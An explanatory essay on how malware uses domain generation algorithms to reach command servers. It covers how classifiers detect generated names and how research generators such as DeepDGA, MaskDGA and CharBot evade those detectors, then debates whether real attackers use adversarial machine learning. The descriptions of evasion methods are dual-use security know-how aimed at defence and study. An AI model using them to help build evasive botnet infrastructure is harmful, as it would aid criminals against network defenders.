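# What the contest over malware-generated domain names shows about machine learning in attack and defence

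## How malware uses generated domain names and how detectors learned to spot them

A domain generation algorithm (DGA) is a procedure in malware that computes many domain names, a few of which the operator registers to regain contact with infected computers. Malware authors began using DGAs between about 2006 and 2009. Since 2016, security researchers have trained neural networks to recognise these names by their spelling. Researchers, in some cases the same people, have also built generators whose names fool the networks. There are now ten years of published evidence on this small contest between machine learning in attack and in defence.

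A DGA helps criminals send orders to a botnet, a group of thousands of infected computers under their control. The orders come from a machine called the command-and-control server. Early malware had the server's address written into it, as *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (2020), by Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues, recounts. Anyone with a copy of the malware could read the address, then block it or get the hosting company to switch the server off. *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots* (2012), by Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, describes the fixed address as a single point of failure, because an operator who loses it loses the whole botnet. Some operators moved to peer-to-peer designs, where infected machines pass orders among themselves, but these are harder to build and maintain.

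With a DGA, malware still contacts a central server, but not at a fixed address. The malware carries an algorithm that generates domain names from a seed, a value shared with the operator that often includes the date. The same algorithm and seed always produce the same list, so the operator can work out in advance which names the infected machines will look up on a given day, without sending them anything.

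### One day of a botnet

In a fictional botnet of 2,000 computers, the malware computes 1,000 domain names from each day's date. On Monday evening the operator computes Tuesday's list, picks the 412th name, registers it for a few dollars and points it at a server.

On Tuesday morning each infected computer generates the same 1,000 names and starts looking them up in order in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into numerical addresses. Nobody has registered the first 411, so each of those lookups returns an NXDomain response, which means the name does not exist. Name 412 returns an address. The computer connects to it, receives its instructions and stops looking up names.

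If the authorities seize one generated domain name, the operator can register another from the same list, and the infected machines will connect to that one instead. The malware also generates a new list each day.

The morning's search produced 411 failed lookups on each of 2,000 machines, or 822,000 in total, which makes the malware harder to hide. Antonakakis and colleagues built their detection system on these failures. A failed lookup doesn't prove infection by itself, because people mistype addresses and badly configured devices look up names that no longer exist. *FANCI* (Schüppen, Teubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google's Chrome browser also looked up random names on purpose, to test whether somebody was tampering with its DNS replies.

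### One name against all of them

The operator needs only one working name, so the defender has to block or seize every name on the list. The most extreme example is the Conficker worm, whose "C" version, according to Antonakakis and colleagues, generated 50,000 names a day across 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .org), each with its own rules about who may register or block names.

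The large list also made it harder for the operator to reach infected machines. Each machine with Conficker-C looked up only 500 of the 50,000 names in a day. If it picked them at random, it had a 1% chance of looking up a given registered name that day, and a nearly 10% chance of looking up at least one of ten. An operator who uses such a long list must therefore either accept slow contact or pay to register more names.

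*DGArchive* (Plohmann, 2015), a talk about an archive of generated domains at the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, reports registration data for some 18.5 million names from 39 malware families, excluding Conficker. Only 0.62% of the names had ever been registered. Nearly three quarters of those registrations came from takedowns, in which defenders bought or seized the names. Everyone else accounted for under 32,000 names, including ordinary businesses whose domains happened to match generated ones.

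### Computing the names in advance

The scheme's weakness is that the algorithm and seed are in the malware on the victim's computer. An analyst who takes the malware apart can recover both and compute the future names as exactly as the operator can, without a classifier. The defender can then put the names on a blocklist, or register some of them first and point them at a harmless server that records which infected machines contact it. This second method is called sinkholing.

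Both sides learned this early. Plohmann lists three events between November 2008 and April 2009 that made DGAs famous. One was Conficker. In another, defenders took down the Srizbi botnet, but its operator used the DGA to regain control. In the third, outsiders used the Torpig botnet's own DGA to take it over.

In *A Comprehensive Measurement Study of Domain Generating Malware*, Plohmann, Yakdan and colleagues (2016) used the method to build a systematic archive, reimplementing the algorithms of 43 malware families and variants and computing all the names that these could produce. Plohmann's talk suggests that the lists hardly overlap with each other or with legitimate sites. Conficker's 125 million short names matched other families' names 15 times, but outside Conficker only one name appeared in the lists of two families. A defender who finds a match can therefore tell that a machine is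 infected and with which malware. Collisions with legitimate sites were more common, but about 90% of the names that somebody had registered before the malware existed came from generators that string dictionary words together, and most of the rest were only five or six characters long.

The biggest use of the method was against Avalanche, a criminal hosting service that supported 21 malware families. Police and prosecutors dismantled it in November 2016, but the infected computers stayed infected and kept generating names and looking them up. So every year the investigators computed the coming names and had the registries block them in advance. Le Pochat and colleagues report that this covered more than 4.3 million names over four yearly rounds. For the vast majority, blocking registration was enough. The few thousand names a year that already had an owner took the most work, because some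 were legitimate. One of the generators could produce ordinary words such as "arbres", French for "trees". Of the 2,542 registered names that prosecutors had to sort in the 2017 round, 1,397 turned out to be benign.

Avalanche shows that the one-against-all asymmetry is a much smaller obstacle when a defender has the algorithm, the seed and cooperative registries, because "all" is a finite list that the defender can then block. But each of those conditions can fail. Antonakakis and colleagues point out that operators may update their malware as often as hourly, or encrypt the part that an analyst needs to read. An operator can also keep the algorithm private and register every domain it generates, which is known as a registered DGA. Or the analyst may know the algorithm but lack the seed for a particular campaign. Analysts can sometimes recover the seed from observed names, and *Open SESAME*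 (2023) describes methods for doing so, each specific to an algorithm that has already been reverse engineered.

Some malware generates domain names from seeds that defenders cannot know in advance. Torpig used a character from the most popular Twitter searches of the day, and Bedep used exchange rates. More recently, the Orchard botnet computed one set of its names from the public balance of a Bitcoin account to which strangers keep sending small sums, according to 360 Netlab's *A new botnet Orchard Generates DGA Domains with Bitcoin Transaction Information* (2022). An unpredictable seed removes the defender's head start, but the operator cannot predict it either, so both have to wait for the value and then race to register the names. Perhaps this is why such seeds were rare. Of the 40 DGAs that Plohmann classified in 2015, only two relied on them, and the other 38 were fully predictable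 to anyone with the algorithm and the seed.

### Four kinds of generator

Plohmann and colleagues sorted DGAs by how they make a name, into four types that later researchers still use. The counts and examples below come from Plohmann's 2015 talk, except for the VolatileCedar name, a rearrangement of "getadobeflashplayer" taken from *Open SESAME*.

| Type | Principle | Example family and name | Families, of 40 |
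|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A sequence of computed numbers, each turned into a character | DirCrypt: vlbqryjd | 34 |
| Hash | The output of a cryptographic hash function, written as letters and digits | Bamital: b83ed4877eec1997fcc39b7ae590007a | 2 |
| Wordlist | Words from a list, joined together | Matsnu: termacceptyear | 3 |
| Permutation | Rearrangements of one starting name | VolatileCedar: egtadobeflashplayer | 1 |

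A person can spot the first two types at a glance. Wordlist names are harder to spot, because many legitimate companies also have names made of two or three English words. The proportions have changed little in a decade. *DRIFT* (Lee, Jung and Jeong, 2026) covers 148 families from the same archive, of which 133 build names from characters and 15 from words.

### From hand-made features to neural networks

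Defenders can predict domain names only for malware that somebody has already reverse-engineered. For other malware, they want a program that estimates whether a machine generated an unfamiliar name. A program that uses only the characters in the name is called a string-only classifier. Other evidence, such as registration records or patterns of failed lookups, is called side information. Side information is often useful, but collecting it takes time and access, and software running on a single laptop may have none.

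The older kind of string-only classifier relies on features, measurements that a human expert thinks will be informative. FANCI, built by Schüppen and colleagues, uses 21 of them. They demonstrate the calculation on a name from their own university, bnxd.rwth-aachen.de, and one from malware, dekh1her76avy0qnelivijwd1.ddns.net. The first is 19 characters long and the second 34. Leaving out the public endings, digits make up none of the first name and a fifth of the second, and the entropy, a measure of how evenly a name spreads over different characters, is 3.64 against 4.05. But vowels make up only 21% of the letters in the university's name, against 30% in the malware's, which makes the university's name look stranger, so no single feature is enough to tell the two kinds apart. FANCI can pass the measurements to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each apply a series of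 tests to the measurements and then vote.

Neural networks can detect generated domains without features designed by experts. Woodbridge, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Domain Generation Algorithms with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time and retains information about earlier elements. Their network takes in the raw characters of a name and outputs a score between 0 (most benign) and 1 (most like a generated domain). During training on names with known labels, it learns letter patterns that help its scores fit the labels. Woodbridge and colleagues argued that malware authors can easily design around hand-made features and that replacing those features takes experts a lot of time, whereas a network only needs retraining when a new malware family appears. They also argued that a network is hard to fool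 without its training data, but later work on evasive generators cast doubt on this.

Comparing detectors requires two numbers. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of generated domains that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate domains that it flags. If the computers in an office look up 100,000 legitimate names in a day, and one infected machine among them looks up 1,000 generated ones, a detector that flags 900 of the generated names has a detection rate of 90%. If it also flags 100 of the legitimate names, its false positive rate is 0.1%, and one alarm in ten is false. Lowering the score at which the detector raises an alarm increases both rates.

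Legitimate names vastly outnumber generated ones on most networks, so even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez say in *A Systematic Literature Review of Adversarial Domain Generation and Defense* (2026) that practical use requires a rate below 0.1%. Woodbridge and colleagues reported a 90% detection rate with one false positive in 10,000, on names from 30 types of malware. In the example office, that would be 900 correct alarms and 10 false ones. The next best method they tried produced twenty times as many false positives. Of the techniques they tested that used only the text of the name, theirs was also the only one that could recognise names from Suppobox, a malware family that joins English words.

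In 2019, Spooren, Preuveneers and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same data in *Detection of Algorithmically Generated Domain Names used by Botnets*. They took 26 malware families, each with at least 100,000 names in Plohmann's archive, and mixed 100,000 names from each family with 100,000 legitimate ones from the registry of a well-known top-level domain. Most earlier researchers had used lists of popular websites, which make the task easier because their names tend to be short and pronounceable. For each family separately, they trained Woodbridge's network and a random forest with FANCI's features on four fifths of the names and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until every name had been used for testing.

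The network averaged 98.7% accuracy and the random forest about 94%. The network matched or beat the forest on all 26 families, and its accuracy varied less between them. Its lowest accuracy was 95.7%, on the banking malware Gozi, where the forest reached 85.7%. The forest was at a disadvantage, though, because Spooren and colleagues removed the ending and subdomains from every name so that both methods would receive only the core string. This made eight of FANCI's features useless.

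The accuracy figures make both detectors look better than they would be in daily use, because half the names in the test were malicious. The network's 98.7% accuracy reflects an average detection rate of 98.9% and a false positive rate of 1.5%. In the example office, it would raise 989 correct alarms and 1,500 false ones. The random forest, with a false positive rate of 6.3%, would raise 6,300 false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but also catch fewer malicious names. Spooren and colleagues give only one setting for each detector.

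Their test was also easier than real use, because every detector had trained on names from the family it then had to recognise. Lee and colleagues came closer to real conditions by training three newer neural detectors on names from a single year and testing them on names from each later year up to 2025, including some from new malware. All three missed more generated domains as the gap between the training and test years grew.

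## The view that the attacker has a lasting advantage

The malware in these tests used generators that, as far as anyone knows, were not designed to fool a neural network. An adversarial DGA is designed to make a learned detector mistake its names for legitimate ones. In 2016, the same year Woodbridge and colleagues published their neural detector, researchers built an adversarial DGA that learned from a neural detector. By 2019, several could get most of their names past the best string-only classifiers. Some researchers conclude that the attacker has a lasting advantage that better detectors of the same kind will not remove.

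Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez make the most general case for this view. They reviewed 32 studies of attacks on DGA detectors and defences against them, and found a structural imbalance in the attacker's favour. An attacker can take as long as necessary to perfect a generator before releasing it, and the finished program is small enough to fit inside malware. A defender has to judge each name while a computer waits, and Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez allow at most 100 milliseconds for this. The detector must also flag fewer than one legitimate name in a thousand. It needs retraining as new malware appears, but a network that learns new families can lose its ability to recognise old ones. In their view, any defence that works will push attackers to change their methods, so no fixed detector can last.

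Peck, Nie and colleagues (2019) claim more narrowly in *CharBot* that string-only classifiers are weak because they rely solely on the characters of a domain name, which an attacker can choose to look legitimate. They speculate that this weakness is inherent in all such detectors.

### Generators that learn from a detector

Defenders developed the first attack. In *DeepDGA*, Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar (2016) trained a generator and a detector against each other, hoping that the generator's names would make useful training data. Two of the three had also worked on that year's neural detector.

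Anderson and colleagues started with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a name into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the name from them. They trained it on the names of the million most popular websites in a ranking by the company Alexa, then split it in two. The half that rebuilds names became the generator, which now received random numbers, and the half that compresses names became the detector. In each round the detector learned to tell the generator's names from real ones, and the generator then learned to produce names that the detector would classify as real. This arrangement is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The initial training took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, and each round took another seven minutes. Rounds after the third made little difference.

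The generated names included "laner", "thellehm" and "spienienitne". To test whether they could fool a detector that had played no part in the training, Anderson and colleagues gave them to a random forest with hand-made features. Although its training data included DeepDGA names, the forest caught only 48% of DeepDGA's output, compared with 85% to 100% for each of ten real malware families. A second forest, trained to recognise only DeepDGA, caught about 93%. The names were therefore still quite different from legitimate ones, and the first forest apparently did badly because it had to cover eleven generators at once. Anderson and colleagues give no false positive rate for either result, so neither figure shows how well the forest would work in practice.

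An attacker usually can't train against the defender's own detector. *MaskDGA* (Sidi, Nadler and Shabtai, 2019) gets around this with a substitute model, which the attacker trains on public data to detect generated names. MaskDGA uses the substitute to find the characters that contribute most to a name being recognised, then replaces them. The method relies on transfer, which means that names altered to evade one detector also evade a different one.

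Sidi and colleagues tested the attack on four published neural detectors. The detectors' average F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.977 to 0.495. The share of generated names they caught fell from about 98% to 57.5%. The attack used a substitute network that was deliberately weaker than the four detectors.

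The test favoured the attack, though. The substitute and its four targets were trained on separate portions of the same dataset, so their training names were very similar. MaskDGA also often used underscores, which were common in the dataset's legitimate names and absent from its malicious ones. Registries do not accept underscores in the names they sell, so some of the measured evasion may have come from names that an operator could not have registered.

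### Generators that copy legitimate names

The other two attacks of 2019 use no machine learning in the generator. Spooren and colleagues, who made the comparison of a random forest with a neural network described earlier, also wrote a generator called DeceptionDGA. They used the published list of FANCI's features to learn what the forest measures. Each new version copied more of the statistics of popular website names, and they trained and tested both detectors on the resulting names.

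| Version | What the names imitate | Accuracy of random forest | Accuracy of neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing (random letters) | 98.7% | 100% |
| 1 | Length | 87.3% | 99.3% |
| 2 | Length and share of vowels | 71.5% | 94.9% |
| 3 | Length and frequency of each character | 72.2% | 92.9% |
| 4 | Length and frequency of character pairs | 59.9% | 85.5% |

Half the names in the test were legitimate, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the earlier office example, the forest would catch 599 of 1,000 names from version 4 and raise 40,100 false alarms, while the network would catch 871 and raise 16,000 false alarms. Both detectors had trained on thousands of DeceptionDGA's own names, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain these errors. Making the network larger and training it for longer raised its accuracy by one percentage point at most.

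Spooren and colleagues had targeted only the forest's features, but the network also performed worse. They point out that this weakens Woodbridge and colleagues' claim that a network is hard to fool without its training data.

CharBot is even simpler. It changes two characters in the name of a popular website, and requires neither knowledge of the detector's features nor a substitute model. Peck and colleagues, some of whom worked at the DNS security company Infoblox, borrowed the idea from typosquatting, in which fraudsters register misspelled versions of well-known names to trick people. They were surprised to find that it also worked on classifiers.

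The main target was an improved version of Woodbridge's network, trained on a million popular names and a million generated names from malware active in 2017. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 96.79% of ordinary generated domains but 5.58% of CharBot's. A random forest with 26 hand-made features caught 85.72% and 1.69% respectively. In the example office, if the malware used CharBot's names, the network's correct alarms would fall from 968 to 56, while its false alarms would stay at 100.

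An operator can't use a generated name that somebody already owns. Peck and colleagues looked up 500 of CharBot's names and found that all of them were unregistered, even though they were near-copies of famous names.

### Why one imitation fools many detectors

These attacks worked on detectors that their designers had not targeted, and on forests as well as networks. Peck and colleagues explain this by noting that any detector has to accept nearly all legitimate names to be usable. A name with the same statistical properties as legitimate ones will tend to get a similar score, so the detector will accept it too. The attacker therefore does not need to know where a particular detector is weak.

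A little probability makes the argument exact. Suppose that a generator produced each possible name exactly as often as it occurs among legitimate names. Any string-only classifier would then flag the same share of both. At a false positive rate of 0.1% its detection rate would also be 0.1%, whatever its design and however long its training. For real generators there is a general limit:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + *d*

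Here *d* is the total variation distance between the distributions of generated and legitimate names. It is the largest difference, over all possible sets of names, between the chance that a generated name falls in the set and the chance that a legitimate one does. An attacker who makes *d* small defeats all string-only classifiers, including any not yet built.

The network caught 5.58% of CharBot's names and would have caught only 0.1% if the imitation had been perfect, so some detectable difference remained. A low detection rate may mean that *d* is small, but it may also mean that the detector has not learned to use the difference that exists. We can't tell from the first-round results which explanation is right. Retraining is a better test of whether the weakness is inherent, and it did raise the detection of CharBot.

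CharBot alters names from Alexa's ranking, and the network had learned what legitimate names look like from the same ranking, so the result might have depended on that overlap. Peck and colleagues checked this by retraining the network with a million presumably legitimate names from real DNS traffic. The two collections shared only 537 names. The table gives the network's detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

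| Source of the names | Network trained with popular websites | Network trained with names from real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malware | 96.8% | 82.0% |
| CharBot | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| DeceptionDGA | 4.0% | 16.6% |
| DeepDGA | 34.0% | 6.2% |

Changing the training data helped the network detect CharBot's names, but it still missed about 85% of them and became worse at catching ordinary malware. This supports the explanation that large collections of legitimate names are so similar that an imitation of one can pass as another.

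The table may also help explain why such a simple attack could match a GAN. DeepDGA has to learn from examples what legitimate names look like, and it makes mistakes. Sidi and colleagues note that it picks each character independently of the others, which can make the name look artificial. CharBot starts from a name a person invented, so the length, vowels and letter pairs are already nearly all right. Peck and colleagues compared several statistics of the names, such as entropy and letter-pair frequency, and found CharBot's much closer to those of popular websites than DeepDGA's. DeceptionDGA's were slightly closer still.

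But which attack does better depends on the detector's training data. The network trained on real traffic caught fewer of DeepDGA's names than of CharBot's. The results show that a simple attack can do about as well as a complex one, but not that it always does better. In tests by Sidi and colleagues, replacing characters at random lowered the detectors' average F1 score to about 0.77, and DeepDGA did no better. MaskDGA, which uses a neural network to choose its characters, did much better than either.

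DeepDGA may also have suffered because it was hard to reproduce. The examples that Anderson and colleagues printed have between 5 and 12 characters, but the DeepDGA names that Peck and colleagues tested were much longer on average than legitimate ones. Sidi and colleagues had to modify the original program because it kept producing a narrow range of names. They also dismissed DeepDGA as impractical for botnets because, they argued, short, readable names are expensive or already taken, such as laner.com, which belonged to an electrical supplier. Peck and colleagues, however, found that 499 of 500 DeepDGA names were unregistered. The difference in length could explain why the two teams disagree.

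GANs appear in over 40% of the studies Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez reviewed, yet simple alterations often evade detectors about as well with almost no effort. They suspect that academics favour complicated designs, and argue that an attacker who wants results with little effort would usually choose fixed rules.

### Small generators and burdened detectors

The generators are small. Peck and colleagues put CharBot at about 163 kB, most of it the list of popular names. DeepDGA needs a trained network of at least 6.5 MB, about forty times as much. DeceptionDGA is 535 lines of code, including the statistics it copies, and it produced over 6,000 names a second on a single thread of an ordinary processor.

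The size of MaskDGA is less clear. Sidi and colleagues give about 10 MB for its substitute model, while Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez give 684 kB for MaskDGA. The model has 160,853 parameters, which would take up about 640 kB at four bytes each, so the smaller figure is possible. Either would fit easily on a desktop computer, but the larger could matter on a cheap connected device such as a camera.

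Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez are also right that long training is no obstacle to the attacker. DeepDGA's 14 hours of training have to be done only once, and the malware needs only the finished generator. But a defender can train offline too. The detector has to be fast only when it is in use, and here their evidence for an imbalance is weak. The one detector speed they quote is 1.91 milliseconds per name, about fifty times faster than their own limit of 100 milliseconds. They mention elsewhere that some networks require an answer in under a millisecond, and this detector would be too slow for those.

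A detector has to judge only the names that computers actually look up, so their comparison of its speed with DeceptionDGA's 6,000 names a second is misplaced. An infected machine that looks up a few hundred names in a morning adds very little to that work, however quickly its malware could generate more. Most of the detectors they cite as needing a lot of memory or outside data use side information, as do networks that analyse the relations between domains, addresses and machines. Sidi and colleagues observe that string-only classifiers became popular partly because they are simple and fast enough for real-time use.

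A much better argument is that defenders have to avoid false alarms. Attackers have no comparable constraint, because when a detector blocks a generated name, the malware has one failed lookup and tries the next name. Accepting more false alarms doesn't improve detection much either. When Peck and colleagues let the network's false positive rate rise tenfold, to 1%, its detection of CharBot rose from 5.58% to 15.5%. In the example office, that means 155 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones.

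How much this matters depends on what the defender uses the detector for. If it has to block the one registered name on the list, it will probably miss it, because its detection rate is 5.58%. If the aim is to find infected machines, the 56 correct alarms would all come from one computer while the 100 false ones would be spread over the whole office, so a defender who counted alarms per machine would have a good chance of noticing the infected one. However, counting alarms uses information beyond the characters in a name, so it does not make the string-only classifier itself any better.

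The older defence of computing the names in advance also still works against adversarial generators, because malware that used CharBot would still carry its algorithm, its list of popular names and its seed. But this defence requires knowing the seed, and Sidi and colleagues count at least 150 new seeds that botnets introduced between 2017 and 2018, more than twice the number of DGAs documented at the time. The first-round attacks therefore favour the attacker mainly where the defender lacks the algorithm or the seed and has no side information.

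### Whether attackers use these techniques

All four attacks came from researchers. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez write in their introduction that "attackers have begun to employ adversarial techniques", but they cite no source. They then describe an arms race, and their examples, DeepDGA and MaskDGA, are also research projects. In their table of the 32 studies, real malware appears only as a source of names for training and testing detectors. They identify no botnet that used an adversarial DGA.

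Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez were unlikely to find attackers using these techniques, because they searched four databases of academic literature and excluded technical blogs, white papers and security advisories, where companies usually describe new malware. They acknowledge this as a significant disadvantage, since new attacks often appear in industry reports months or years before academics write about them. Their review therefore can't establish whether attackers use these techniques.

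The laboratory evidence behind the general claim is uneven too. Only four of the 32 studies come with public code. A quarter tested whether an attack transfers to other detectors, and about 40% dealt with the practical conditions that the argument for an imbalance depends on. Because the studies used different data and measures, Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez advise readers to treat comparisons between them as indications of a trend.

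Peck and colleagues claim only that criminals could use CharBot, and their evidence for this is good. The program is tiny, its names were available to register, and it evaded detectors of quite different designs. They expected attackers to prefer simple methods to complex ones, and considered CharBot ideal for real malware. If they are right, malware authors could have had most of the benefit of adversarial machine learning since 2019 with very little work. Yet most known malware kept its old generators.

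## The view that real attackers have little need of adversarial machine learning

Spam filters, phishing detectors and antivirus programs also use machine learning, and researchers have published sophisticated attacks on all of them. Criminals seem to get by with much simpler attacks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the fullest case for this view. The paper, which appeared at a conference in 2023, was written by researchers at two universities and at Meta, Norton and the AI security company Robust Intelligence.

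A gradient measures how each small change to an input would change a model's output. An attacker who has the model, or a good copy, can use gradients to find the changes that best disguise a malicious file or web page. MaskDGA chooses its characters in roughly this way. But Apruzzese and colleagues recall that people from industry at a research seminar in July 2022 kept remarking that "real attackers guess". Their paper grew out of those discussions.

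Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both this paper and DeepDGA. The two papers are compatible, because DeepDGA was meant to give defenders training data, and the later paper also treats laboratory attacks as worth studying.

Apruzzese and colleagues agree that criminals evade learned detectors, often successfully, and their claim is only about the methods used. CharBot, which only changes two characters in a famous domain name, would count as one of the simple tactics they describe. Their view could therefore explain why criminals would pass over a GAN, but not why they would pass over CharBot.

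### Evidence from industry

One case study describes four layers in Facebook's defences against spam. The top layer checks for scripts acting in place of people, another for fake or stolen accounts, and a third for unusual behaviour, such as posting very fast. Only the last layer examines the content of a post, and this is where the neural networks that researchers usually attack are most useful. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times, so it is hard to improve an attack by trial and error. Spam also earns so little per post that spammers have to post in bulk, which exposes them to the upper layers.

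The case shows why fooling a content model in a laboratory may not be enough to fool the system around it. But it is a description of a design, with no figures for how much spam gets through. It is also less informative about patient attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that a spammer who posts rarely and imitates ordinary users is harder to catch, but they expect few such spammers because the effort isn't worthwhile.

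For direct evidence of what attackers do, the researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then obtained the logs of a security company's phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to recognise pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. It could not confidently classify 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most popular targets, and sent them to human analysts.

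Two of the authors looked through about 4,600 of the uncertain pages to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The others were just unlike its training data, for instance because a brand had a new logo. Of the 100 pages, 25 altered the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 used cropping, and 16 left out the company's name altogether. Phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

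This is good evidence that simple tricks can still confuse a commercial detector. It is weaker evidence about whether attackers compute gradients, because a blurred logo looks much the same either way. Apruzzese and colleagues say the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker, but they think it sensible to conclude that attackers would choose the easier method when it works.

The third case is a 2021 competition in which contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Each time a team submitted a page, the detectors returned the probability that it was phishing. Teams that used fewer of these queries ranked higher. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries and finished on the last of the 42 days. A contestant working alone used 608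 queries but finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team used 9,982, apparently by automating the work.

The winners had considered training a copy of the detectors, but this takes many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries, which researchers often use to measure what an attack requires, leaves out the time and skill of the people involved. But the competition is a poor guide to how criminals would choose, because its rules penalised queries. The automated attack worked every time and probably took little human effort, so without that penalty it might have been the best of the four for the resources it used.

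An appendix also describes a malware competition from 2020. The winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector by embedding the malware in other programs. Those detectors included the winner of the defensive half of the contest, which stopped 77% of all the malware submitted.

### Counting the attacker's costs

Most academic work could not have shown which attacks are worth a criminal's time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, among the 1,549 that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% experimented on images, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. About 80% reproduced only a model, without the other components of a real system. Just over a quarter did not mention costs. Three papers gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

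Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to include costs in the threat model, the description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A system's designer would first judge how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with what the attack would cost, including working time. The designer would then combine that likelihood with the potential damage to estimate the risk. A defence is worth building if it costs less than the harm it prevents.

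Apruzzese and colleagues illustrate the economics with a Twitter discussion from July 2022. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part of an attack is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no common feature a defender could recognise, not calculating an adversarial example. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if somebody used them at scale. Battista Biggio, a prominent researcher in the field, replied that looking for blind spots was still useful because it makes attacks harder. Apruzzese and colleagues think both had a point, since Berlin was talking about mass attacks and academics tend to imagine subtle ones.

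However, a company's priorities are not a reliable measure of the harm. In an example from the same paper, ransomware gets past a detector and the customer pays the ransom, but the company that sold the detector may lose very little because its contract usually protects it.

### When a robust model repays its cost

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025; first released as a preprint in 2023) applies similar reasoning to the defender. A robust model is one that an attacker can't easily fool with small changes to its input. Training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model, and the robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

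Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy *A*, that a share *p* of its inputs are attacks, and that making it robust lowers its accuracy by *z*. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one is wrong about attacks only as often as about anything else. If all errors cost the same and training is free, the two models break even when

*z* = *A* × *p*

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, *z* is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model is then worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, and the extra cost of training it raises that minimum.

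The result depends heavily on how much worse a missed attack is assumed to be than an ordinary error. If it is ten times as harmful, the same calculation shows that the robust model remains worthwhile until its accuracy falls to about 86%. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the harms can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster has moved a loan beyond the reach of the courts. The calculation is therefore useful for organising a decision, but it supports their general advice against robust models only where attacks are rare or do little harm.

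Raff and colleagues judge that adversarial machine learning attacks are rare for most companies. An attacker who knows everything about a model has probably already broken into the company and has easier ways to do damage. Malware authors can use "packing" tools, which obscure a program's contents, instead of calculating how to fool an antivirus model. However, Raff and colleagues rate evasion as realistic when the attacker knows little or only part of how a model works, which is the case for adversarial DGAs. They based these ratings on their own judgement rather than on measurements.

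Raff and colleagues often prefer to change something outside the model. A company can restrict who may query the model, add rules written by people, or replace the model regularly so that an attack stops working. In one of their eight examples, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's facial recognition, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have added fingerprints, or a cryptographic key issued in person. This is the only one of the eight examples in which criminals clearly made money by evading a model, and they used machine learning to imitate a face, not to calculate a weakness in the detector.

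Researchers took apart the antivirus product Cylance and found text that it associated with harmless programs. When they added this text to malware, Cylance classified it as benign. Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few workable remedies, because anybody could obtain the product and study it. This is a large exception for the security industry, which installs much of its software on customers' machines. Raff and colleagues also recommend robust models for banks, governments and suppliers whose models many other companies use.

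### Successful evasion may go unseen

All these arguments depend on attacks being rare, and the evidence for that comes mostly from attacks that somebody noticed. The phishing study is a clear example, because its 100 pages came from those the detector was uncertain about. An attack that worked perfectly would have made the detector confident that the page was legitimate, so the analysts would never have seen it. The study could therefore find clumsy evasion much more easily than skilful evasion.

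Criminals also have good reason to test their malware where defenders can't watch. *Attacks against machine learning*, a post on the security site elie.net, describes underground services, some offering a warranty, that adjust malicious files until detectors miss them. Customers don't need to know anything about machine learning. These services blur the distinction between guessing and optimising, since repeated testing is a form of optimisation even if nobody computes a gradient.

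Each company sees only its own traffic. The phishing logs covered one detector, one month and 40 targets, so they could not reveal an attack designed for a competitor's product, or one that a government used against a few people. Public databases also miss attacks that the victims never discover. According to *Operationalizing Cyber Attack Prediction* (2026), organisations lack practical ways to monitor their models for signs of such manipulation.

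For the same reason, practitioners' indifference is weak evidence for this view. When researchers asked them about defending their models, a common answer was "Why do so?" But Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed data scientists and engineers and found that many of the obstacles were organisational. Some lacked the means to assess the risk.

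As a partial solution, Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of a model's decisions by hand, which has to include inputs that the model confidently accepted. If 3,000 randomly chosen acceptances contain no attack, a defender can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of acceptances. A system that accepts 100,000 items a day could still be letting through nearly 100 attacks daily. Random checks can therefore rule out widespread evasion, but not rare attacks on high-value targets, and they work only if the person checking can recognise an attack.

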